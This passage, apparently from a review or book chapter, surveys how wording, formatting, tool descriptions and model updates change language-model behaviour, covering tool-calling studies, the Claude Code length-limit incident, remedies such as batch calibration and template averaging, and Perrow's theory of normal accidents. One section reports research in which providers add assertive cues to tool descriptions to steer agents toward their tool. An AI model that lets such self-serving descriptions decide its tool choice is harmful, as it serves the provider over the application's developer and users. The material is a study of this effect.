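2. The model writes a call in an agreed format:

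```
{"name": "country_info.capital", "parameters": {"country": "Brazil"}}
```

3. The program reads the call, finds the function with that name and runs it with the value "Brazil".
4. The program adds the function's result, "Brasília", to the prompt and runs the model again.
5. The model answers the user or writes another call.

The model never sees the code behind a tool. If the description of "largest_city" promised the capital, the model would have no way of knowing better until the program returned "São Paulo". Several texts can affect the outcome of this one call:

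| Text | Usual author | What its wording can affect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer of the application | Whether the model calls a tool, and how much it writes |
| Request | User | The choice of tool and the values in the call |
| Tool names and descriptions | Developer of the tool | The choice of tool |
| Parameter names and descriptions | Developer of the tool | The values and their format |
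| The other tools and their order | Developer of the application | The choice of tool |
| Result or error message | The tool's program | Whether the model answers, tries again or gives up |

Zhou and colleagues collected public bug reports in which tool descriptions or system prompts caused problems. In one, a model asked to summarize a document chose the search tool instead of the tool for whole documents, and the developers fixed this by editing the descriptions. In another, a parameter description wrongly gave "1h ago" as the default time. Agents followed the description and sent "1h ago", but the program accepted only "-1h", "now" or a formal timestamp.

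### Descriptions that attract more calls

Several tools often do the same job. The Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes it easy to connect a model to tools from many providers, so one program may offer two weather services or three search engines. The model has to choose between them by reading the descriptions their providers wrote.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested whether a provider can get models to choose its tool more often by editing only the description. With suitable edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as competing tools with the original descriptions. If a model always picked exactly one of two tools, a ratio of ten to one would give the edited tool 91% of the calls, compared with 50% if the model had no preference.

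The researchers also tested different edits against one another and extended the test to 17 models. In a poster on the study, Faghih and colleagues report that the most effective edits were assertive cues, which push the model to use the tool, and combinations of several edits.

These edits add a claim by recommending the tool, so they are not paraphrases. A person choosing between two services might also give that claim some weight, but it comes from the party that benefits from it, and what the tool does stays the same. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the effect because either tool would return a correct answer. If a provider rewrote its description and drew calls away from a cheaper competitor, the application's developer might notice only from the bill.

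Reordering the tools in a prompt preserves its meaning. *BiasBusters* gave seven models sets of equivalent tools from different providers and found that they either stuck to one provider or favored tools near the start of the list. A program that lists its tools in a different order may therefore use different providers. The preference for early tools resembles the position bias in multiple-choice questions.

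### Paraphrases of requests and tools

Rewording has a much smaller effect when only one tool fits the request. Zhou and colleagues gave 21 models 199 requests from five existing tests, each with one correct call. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, except OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public. In separate versions, the researchers paraphrased the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions, or added typos to the request. A typical paraphrase changed "Find the type of gene mutation based on" to "Identify the kind of gene mutation associated with". In a parameter description, "Name of the game" became "Title of the game".

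All 21 models lost accuracy on average over these four changes, but none lost more than 4.9 points. The average loss across the models, calculated from their detailed results, was 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for each model extends about 7 points in either direction, so the loss for any single model could be zero or as much as 10 points. The small losses across all the models suggest a real effect, though the results are not independent because every model answered the same 199 requests. These averages also combine paraphrases with typos, so they don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

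This result need not conflict with the tenfold differences that Faghih and colleagues found. In the gene example, the only other tool lists items that players can collect in a video game, and no reasonable paraphrase would lead a model to pick it. When two tools do the same job, neither is clearly the better choice, so a few words can decide which one the model picks, just as a small shift in probability matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. The added recommendations were also a stronger intervention than a neutral paraphrase.

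Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor that found larger losses. Rephrasing requests and changing the set of tools reduced performance by 13% to 19%. Many of the errors were values that did not match the answer key, so strict matching may account for some of the loss.

### Tools that change after release

Tool developers rename parameters, rewrite documentation and add functions after other people have built software on their tools. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) calls this interface drift and distinguishes three forms. A tool's description may contain an outdated example or marketing language, its parameters may be renamed or reordered, or the tool list may include an extra tool with a similar description. The paper tests each change on 300 dialogues with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, with the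 answer key updated to match the new parameter names.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net loss in correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 of 300 |
| Parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 of 300 |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 of 300 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 of 300 |

The "before" column covers four runs of the same original prompts at temperature zero, yet the number of correct calls varied between 227 and 230. The loss of two calls after the parameter changes is smaller than that three-call spread, and the loss of four after the description changes is only slightly larger.

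At least one of the description changes gave the model false information about the tool, because an outdated example used a parameter's former name. The small loss therefore suggests that Qwen3.5-9B could cope with both different wording and a mild inaccuracy.

However, each of these dialogues originally came with only one tool. A new description could make the model fill in the call wrongly or skip it, but couldn't make it choose a competing tool. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the situation Faghih and colleagues studied. Only adding a second tool gave the model a choice, and that change did the most damage. It left the original call correct, but it wasn't a rewording. A developer checking whether a description is safe to edit should test it alongside all the other tools the model will see.

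On a second set of 200 requests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined more changes and added three similar tools. Qwen3.5-9B got 45 calls wrong that it had originally got right. GPT-4o-mini was much steadier; its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0%, a net loss of five calls.

All 45 of Qwen's new errors were calls that a program could recognize as invalid or incomplete, for instance because a required value was missing. The same was true of 20 of the 22 new errors in the 300 dialogues. The other two calls had the right form but the wrong content, so a format check would not have detected them.

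When Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the model a list of the detected errors and asked it to correct the call, accuracy on the second set rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate comparison, sending the same prompt again raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%. About a quarter of the corrected calls had been wrong even before the interface changed, so the repair also fixed errors that the change had not caused. Llama-4-Scout, which often left out the name of the tool, gained only 3 points.

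The researchers designed these changes themselves, so it is unclear how often real tools change in this way. As a partial check, they examined 11 entries from the published change logs of the note-taking service Notion and the payment company Stripe. Six entries matched the researchers' changes to descriptions or parameters, three resembled the addition of a tool, and two were larger redesigns that the researchers had not tested.

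### False and misleading tool information

The largest accuracy losses in *AgentRobustBench* come from changes in content. In one group of tests, accuracy fell by roughly 40 points when the user also asked for a cheap or quick option and the list included a rival tool whose name could end in "Budget" or "Fast". The most common error was choosing the rival for its name even though its description listed a higher cost. A careful reader could avoid that error, but the request, the tools and sometimes the correct answer differ from the original, so the drop can't be compared with the loss of under 5 points from paraphrases and typos.

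In another group, the program answered the model's first call with an error message, such as a timeout or a rejected password, and accuracy fell by about 30 points. A model earned credit only if it then made the correct call again. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but after a rejected password it may be more helpful to tell the user. Some of the responses marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable.

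*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on longer tasks with information removed, irrelevant material added or errors introduced. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers tasks across several software applications. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. These results concern poor information, not different wordings of the same information.

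For one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues compared edits to the tools according to how much of the tool list they altered. The right-hand column converts the percentages back into tasks:

| Edit to the tools | Tests | Drop in success | Net loss in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, false description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
| Change to the permitted values of a parameter | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
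| Nonexistent tool added | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
| Tool removed | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

The smallest edit, which changed only the description of a tool for reading text files, did the most damage. The new description incorrectly stated that the tool could open only files with certain extensions, so an agent relying on it might never have tried to open a file it needed. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message and can sometimes work around the problem, but a false description produces no error message.

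This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between four lost tasks and one. Each task ran once per version, at the provider's default temperature, so run-to-run variation could explain much of the difference. The edits also affected different sets of tasks, and Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

The edit changed few words, but it altered what the tool appeared to do. The separator and synonym changes in the earlier experiments were not meant to alter meaning in this way. The finding is a reason to check that tool descriptions are true, but it does not support the idea that a harmless rewording can cause a 21-point loss.

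Agents also seem to accept false information without much suspicion. Xu and colleagues read the complete records of 30 failed runs, covering 13 tasks. In each run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed version of a task that it had completed with the original information. In 27 runs, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13 runs, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because the researchers looked only at failures, these records can't show how often the model noticed a problem and recovered.

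### The length limit in Claude Code

Edits to a system prompt can have side effects that ordinary testing misses. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints to three separate changes:

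| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | March 4 | April 7 |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 |

Only the last of these changed the wording of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write more than its predecessor, so developers added two length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The instructions were to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

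Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it chose. It introduced the instruction on April 16 with the new model. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20 and concluded that it had harmed coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

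The new text changed the prompt's meaning by telling the model to write less. Shorter answers were intended, but the limit on message length unexpectedly made the code worse too. Anthropic remarks in the same post that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems". One possible explanation is that the text between tool calls helped the model keep track of its work, and the limit left too little room for it. The company does not say whether it tested this.

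A 3% drop is easy to miss. If a model solves half of a set of tasks and a new prompt lowers that rate by 3 percentage points, a tester would need about 4,400 independent results for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual significance level. Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number considerably, but a tester with a small or unsuitable set of tasks would still be likely to miss the effect.

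This finding calls for some caution for the same reason: engineers who remove many lines and look at many evaluations will see some drops by chance. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size, report the run-to-run variation, or say whether 3% means percentage points or a relative loss. Chance is a less likely explanation because the score dropped in both models. But without details of the other prompt changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much the instruction alone would have lowered the score.

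The users' complaints also don't measure the effect of the instruction, because they began more than a month before it existed and the two other faults had affected different groups of users at different times. The overlap made the decline look broad and inconsistent, and at first Anthropic did not reproduce it in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

Anthropic announced several safeguards:

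- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- Its engineers will keep testing what each line does by removing it, and new software will make prompt changes easier to review.
- Instructions written for one model should reach only that model. The length limits had also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
- Changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work will go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually.
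- More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### An unchanged prompt on an updated model

A developer who leaves a prompt unchanged can also get different behavior when the provider updates the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still a clear example of the problem.

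One of the tasks was to decide whether a number was prime. The 1,000 numbers were half prime and half composite, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Chen and colleagues asked with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| Accuracy | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
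| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

In March, the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points. In June, it had almost no effect, because GPT-4 did not follow it and usually answered immediately. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called nearly every number composite. A developer who had seen the instruction help in March would have had no reason to expect this change.

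GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March, it tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps, sometimes concluding that the number was prime. In those cases, its stated answer was wrong even though its reasoning was right. The June version reasoned before answering, which made the same instruction useful.

The most direct failure for software occurred in programming tasks. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to return "the code only" and counted an output as directly executable if it ran as delivered and passed the tests. The share of directly executable outputs fell from 52.0% in March to 10.0% in June. The code itself had become more accurate, but the June version put extra formatting around it, so a program that ran the whole output would fail. The forwarding program fails in the same way when it receives the correct department name inside a sentence it can't read.

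OpenAI offered developers the March and June versions separately. A developer who had requested the March version by name would have kept the old behavior for as long as that version remained available. One who used whichever version was current could have seen working software fail without any change to the prompt.

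## Methods that reduce the sensitivity

Most of the remedies described so far deal with one source of variation, such as a bias toward certain labels, the order of the answer options or an unfamiliar delimiter. Researchers tested them on different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which works best. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods under the same conditions. The tests used eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and 52 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 1,000 questions each. As in FormatSpread, the formats differed in capitals, separators, spacing and option labels.

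The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two few-shot examples. For each task, the researchers measured the spread over ten formats with and without a given method. They credited the method with an improvement on a model if it lowered the average spread over the 52 tasks by a statistically significant amount. They also ranked the methods by the quality of their answers, with 1 as the best rank:

| Method | What it needs | Runs per input | Average rank, balanced labels | Average rank, unbalanced labels |
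|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot prompt | Nothing extra | 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch calibration | Probabilities, a batch of inputs | 1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Averaging over templates | Probabilities | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Penalty for unstable answers | Probabilities | about 5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Labeled data, access to the model's weights | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ranks use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a program that always gives the same label. In the unbalanced version, one label was correct for 90% of the questions.

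### Batch calibration

Batch calibration corrects a model's lean toward certain labels. It resembles contextual calibration but estimates the lean from real inputs instead of an empty one:

1. Run the model on a batch of inputs in the same format, and record the log-probability of each label.
2. Average each label's log-probability over the batch.
3. For each input, subtract these averages from the labels' log-probabilities and choose the label with the highest result.

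corrected score(label) = log p(label | input) − batch average of log p(label)

Suppose a model gives four film reviews probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being positive. Without calibration, it labels all four positive. Subtracting the batch averages has the same effect as raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 77%, so the last two reviews are labelled negative. This removes a bias if those two are in fact negative, but creates two errors if all four are positive.

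In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six, more than any other method. It needs no labeled data and adds almost no computation, but it works only for classification.

Batch calibration also assumes that the labels are about equally common. When 90% of the questions had the same correct label, its average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt. If a company used it to screen messages for rare fraud, it would misclassify many harmless messages as fraud.

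### Averaging over several templates

Another approach is to ask the same question in several templates and combine the answers by averaging. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) proposed this after testing 21 models on four classification datasets. With a poor template, even the strongest models could do no better than guessing, and the best template for one model was often not the best for another, even within the same model family. With averaging, the developer does not need to find a single good template.

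The method adds up each label's probability over N templates, divides by N and chooses the label with the highest average:

average p(label) = (1 / N) × Σ_i p(label | input, template i)

One method is to average the model's probabilities across several prompt templates. For example, three templates may give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is about 0.67, so the combined answer is "yes", although the second template alone would have given "no". This takes three runs per message instead of one, so a service that handles 10,000 messages a day would need 30,000 runs.

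Averaging over five templates significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy compared with the ordinary prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues found that one of the templates sometimes performed badly and distorted the average. For example, if "yes" is correct and three templates give it probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the average is only 0.42. A majority vote would still give "yes", because it counts each template's answer equally, regardless of confidence.

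Neither averaging nor voting helps when most templates share the same error. If a model gives the correct answer "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 under three templates, both methods still produce "no" and use three times the compute of a single template. When three templates are each wrong on 20% of the questions, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4% if their errors are independent, but still on 20% if they are always wrong on the same questions.

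Averaging also covers only what the developer varies. If a user's message contains a misleading typo, all five templates will contain it too.

### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive to formatting than the small models. Seleznyov and colleagues tested them on ten of the 52 tasks. Because companies often withhold the probabilities, the researchers used majority voting instead of averaging:

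| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompt | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary prompt | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3, ordinary prompt | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 points |

On some tasks, the spread for these two models still reached 8 to 10 points. Their average spreads, however, are close to what random flips on individual questions would produce. If any two formats gave different results on a random 10% of 1,000 questions, ten formats would have a spread of about 2 points even if all were equally good.

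Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but it left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of these models' errors were probably common to several formats, because voting should have corrected a good share of the errors if many had been independent. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the templates for each vote. If the compared votes shared templates, that alone would have made their scores more alike.

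Part of the small models' disadvantage may come from scoring. The standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across formats was 16 points when it had to write an answer that matched the key exactly, but 1.5 points with likelihood scoring. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (5.5 points against 3), but accuracy varied more with written answers for all eight models. The small models' results in the table above look more like those for written answers.

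Seleznyov and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most probable label wherever possible. Hua and colleagues found larger swings with likelihood scoring, but some of their templates asked for a full sentence, and a judge model graded the written answers. In Seleznyov and colleagues' study, the few-shot examples always showed a short answer, and the rule for grading written answers was strict. Choosing the most probable label is an easy remedy for software with a fixed list of answers, as long as the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with one of them.

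### Penalizing unstable answers

Sensitivity-aware decoding lowers the score of an answer whose probability changes a lot when the input changes slightly. In the version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, a program replaces 15% of the input's tokens with random ones, repeats this several times and calculates how much each answer's probability varies:

score(answer) = 0.7 × p(answer | input) − 0.3 × variance of p(answer)

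Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.45 and a variance of 0.16, while answer B has a probability of 0.40 and a variance of 0.01. A scores 0.267 and B scores 0.277, so the model gives B, which is less probable but has a lower variance.

This method ranked last with both balanced and unbalanced labels, and the paper does not conclude that it reduces the spread. Unlike a new separator, random tokens damage the content of a question, so an answer that depends on the question's important words will look unstable even though it should change when those words disappear.

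The penalty has very little effect when there are only two possible answers. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, they have the same variance, so the program subtracts the same amount from both.

### Fine-tuning on varied formats

Unlike the methods above, fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new data. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. They trained on up to 1,000 questions per task, each in several formats, and tested on separate questions.

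The fine-tuned models were by far the most accurate, but they were hardly less sensitive to the prompt. The spread in accuracy across prompts fell significantly for one of the eight models, rose for another and did not clearly change for the other six. The improvement in accuracy probably comes mainly from training on correct answers to the same tasks, because training on about 50,000 short-answer examples from a different, general dataset gave lower accuracy than the ordinary prompt.

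They also added a consistency loss, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for giving different probabilities under two formats of the same question:

loss = error under format 1 + error under format 2 + β × difference between the two distributions

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and β sets its weight. Adding it led to lower accuracy and a higher spread than training on varied formats alone.

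### Resolving conflicts between templates

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, offers one explanation of why mixed training has a limited effect. Sadrieh examined gradients, the numbers that determine the direction in which training changes each weight. When the same questions appeared in several templates, 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B had at least two gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their overall size.

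Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, tries to prevent this cancellation:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template of the same questions.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining values. The sign of the sum decides the direction of the change.
4. Average only the values with that sign, and use the result to update the weight.

If three templates give values of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 for a weight, the ordinary average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES leaves out the negative value and averages the other two, which gives +0.45.

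Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with different tasks. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of a question's score across templates, averaged over questions that the model could solve with at least one template. Sadrieh scored the written answers by how many words they shared, in the same order, with the reference answer (Rouge-L). The table compares Prompt-TIES with simply mixing all the templates at random:

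| Model | Average score, mixed / Prompt-TIES | Variance, written answers | Variance, likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 / 50.0 | 0.114 / 0.067 | 0.165 / 0.151 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8 / 54.1 | 0.124 / 0.056 | 0.064 / 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 / 64.3 | 0.031 / 0.026 | 0.154 / 0.149 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9 / 55.0 | 0.033 / 0.034 | 0.057 / 0.058 |

The thesis reports that Prompt-TIES nearly halves the variance on the two small models, but this holds only for written answers. Under likelihood scoring, the reductions are only 8% and 2%. Sadrieh considers likelihood scoring less informative because it can hide changes in what a model would write. However, the Llama models' variance was higher under likelihood scoring, so it did not hide their sensitivity. Prompt-TIES may therefore have reduced variation in the wording of the answers more than in the choice between them.

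The benefit was small or absent on the two larger models. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA, which was used only for those two, makes gradients harder to combine. The experiment can't show whether size or training method reduced the benefit, because both changed together.

Scores also still differed between whole templates. Llama 3.2 1B scored 30.4 with its worst templates and 59.4 with its best after Prompt-TIES, compared with 30.9 and 62.3 after mixed training. A related paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), reports that the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of average performance after every kind of training tested. The paper found that putting only one template in each training batch improved the worst results most reliably, but it also recommends mixing templates at random, the schedule preferred in the thesis. Using several templates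 evidently matters more than the choice between these two schedules.

### Consistency on new tasks

Both works also report tests of the consistency loss, and the thesis gives figures that show where it fails. The numbers below measure how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer differ between templates, so lower values mean a more consistent model. The first row averages three runs, each trained on a different single template.

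| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, trained tasks | Llama 3.2 1B, new tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, trained tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.120 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| Mixed templates | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Consistency loss | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

Both methods made the models far more consistent on new questions from the trained tasks. On new tasks, the advantage disappeared for the smaller model and was modest for the larger one. The models had apparently learned to treat the training templates alike, but not to ignore wording in general.

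*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer with a training method that needs no correct answers. The model answers each question in all the available wordings, and if more than half of its answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training target for every wording. The method also pulls the model's less confident predictions toward its more confident ones across wordings of the same question. Agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average over 11 datasets. It also rose in 64 of the 80 combinations that used different datasets for training and testing.

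This training has much the same effect as a majority vote, but the finished model needs only one run per question. The training also has the same weakness, because a wrong answer that most wordings produce becomes the training target.

### Four forms of the same question

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the answer as well as the wording. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions, with three paraphrases of each form. Human reviewers judged that 92% of a sample kept the correct answer.

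A model solved a form if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The researchers then divided the share of questions solved in all four forms by the share solved in at least one. These are the results for GLM4-9B, an open-weight model:

| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| More multiple-choice questions | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
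| 30% of questions in all forms | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| All questions in all forms | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

Multiple-choice training used as much data as the 30% version, but only the varied training helped the model solve more questions in all four forms, so extra practice alone does not explain the gain. The ratio also rose from 10.0% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.9% to 33.3% for GLM4-32B.

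The low ratios partly reflect differences in difficulty between the answer forms, so they do not show that wording changes most answers. A model can get a true-or-false statement right by guessing, which inflates the share of questions solved in at least one form. Recalling an answer is also harder than recognizing it in a list. The untrained model solved only 24.8% of the fill-in questions, so it could not have solved more than that in all four forms. Of the questions it solved as fill-ins, it solved 49% in every form, and full training raised this to 60%. By the definition used for meaning-preserving changes, a new answer form is a different task, so the study addresses a related problem.

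### Kinds of change absent from training

A developer who can't foresee how users will write needs training that also helps with unfamiliar kinds of change. Neither Prompt-TIES nor the four-form training has been shown to do this. Sadrieh tested on new tasks with their own templates, but these varied only in paraphrase and structure, as the training templates did. Sadrieh notes that typos were not tested. Liu and colleagues trained on all four forms and held none out for testing. They also tested on an outside set of reasoning problems, but used three of the same forms, and accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. Training on three forms and testing on the fourth would have been more informative.

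Other studies also test on material close to their training data. Seleznyov and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar separators, capitals and spacing. The new combinations made little difference, but training had barely reduced the spread to begin with. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) took models trained on a single kind of change and tested them only against changes at the same level, such as characters or words. Hejabi and colleagues found gains on formats held back from training, but those formats were further prompt variations for the same datasets.

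Hejabi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues of CoIN, a method that trains a model to represent paraphrases of an instruction similarly and different questions differently. The researchers trained the model only on paraphrases, then tested it on other changes: typos, replaced words, random text at the end of the instruction, and translations. Accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than after ordinary instruction tuning. It is unclear how much of this gain came from CoIN's training objective. When Sadrieh and Štefánik compared CoIN with plain training on several templates, CoIN gave a higher average score on only one of their four models.

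## Whether designers can list the failure conditions in advance

Every test and remedy described so far starts from kinds of change that somebody has thought of, such as a new separator or a paraphrase. Engineers protect many machines in a similar way. They list the conditions under which each part fails and add a safeguard for each one. There is an argument that no such list can be complete for software built on a language model. It has four premises:

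- The model's output depends on features of the prompt that have no bearing on its meaning.
- Designers can't work out which features matter from the specification of the task, or carry the answer over from another model.
- Changes combine in ways that tests of single changes don't reveal.
- Designers don't control all the text that reaches the model.

If all four premises hold, the designers' list will always miss some failure conditions. That alone does not establish how often failures happen or how much damage they do, and most objections to the argument concern those two questions.

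### The evidence for the four premises

It is well established that irrelevant features of a prompt sometimes change a model's answer, which is all the premise requires. Even Hua and colleagues, who attribute most of the reported sensitivity to scoring, found that 27% of their hand-graded questions had a right answer under one template and a wrong one under another. The size of the effect in the strongest current models is less certain. *Brittlebench* reports similar patterns in three further model families, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral, but its harshest changes damage the text more than most users would.

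Designers can't tell from a specification such as "sort messages by department" whether a colon after "Message" will affect the result. Experience with another model doesn't help much either, because formats that suited one model in FormatSpread often did not suit another. Some lessons do carry over, such as putting the space in the same token as the answer letter, which helped all 15 models in *Mind the Gap*.

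In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program can predict which prompts a model will answer correctly. They took 11,469 trivia questions, had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo write nine variations of each, and recorded which prompts the models answered correctly. They then used several methods to predict these results. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

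| Share of correct predictions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own prediction | 47–49% | 17% |
| Trained predictor adapted from search engines | 65–66% | 71% |
| Always predicting a wrong answer | 52–55% | 89% |

Llama predicted that almost all its answers would be correct. The trained predictor was only moderately better than a constant guess on TriviaQA, and worse on HotpotQA, where most answers were wrong.

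These results are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than they appear to be. A predictor can score well by detecting which questions are easy, even if it cannot predict how a rewording changes the model's answer. A better test would give the predictor two wordings of the same question, only one of which the model answered correctly, and check whether it picks that one. Some variations also changed the question's meaning. One turned "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" into a question about a "geographical location", to which "Khartoum" is no longer the only reasonable answer.

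The evidence is thinnest for combined changes. Most of it comes from *Brittlebench*, which applied pairs of changes to one small model on one test. Some pairs did far more harm than the separate losses would suggest. A second change rarely offset the harm from the first, so the direction of the combined effect was fairly predictable even though its size was not. The irregular results along FormatSpread's chains of edits also suggest that the size is hard to predict, but noise may explain part of them.

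Designers of most software built on language models don't control all the text the model receives. Users write their own messages, programs insert passages from documents and web pages, and tools return results. The provider may also replace the model. A company that uses a downloaded model to sort a fixed archive is an exception, because it controls both the text and the model and can run the whole archive and inspect the results.

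### Perrow's interactive complexity

The argument resembles one that the sociologist Charles Perrow made about nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His starting point was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which four failures coincided. Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that three of the four had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

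Perrow's explanation was that the plant's parts could affect one another in ways nobody had planned. In his 1984 book, he calls this tendency interactive complexity and describes it as "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". Another passage, quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*, defines complex interactions as those in which one component can affect others "outside the normal production sequence".

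*Accidents, Normal* lists eight marks of a complex system. Several of them fit software built on a language model:

| Mark of a complex system | Counterpart in the software |
|---|---|
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several functions) | One model reads the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message |
| Feedback loops | An agent's output becomes part of its next prompt |
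| Indirect information | Developers see answers and scores, but not what caused them |
| Limited understanding | Researchers found no feature that reliably predicts how much formatting affects a task |

A separator is meant to mark where a field ends. When it also changes which label the model chooses, it has an effect the prompt's author did not plan.

Perrow's theory is about failures, though. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book, a system is interactively complex if two or more separate failures can interact unexpectedly. A dash in place of a colon is not a failure, because nothing has broken. If the model then answers wrongly, one component has failed once, which Perrow would call a component failure. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that even the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable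 mistakes.

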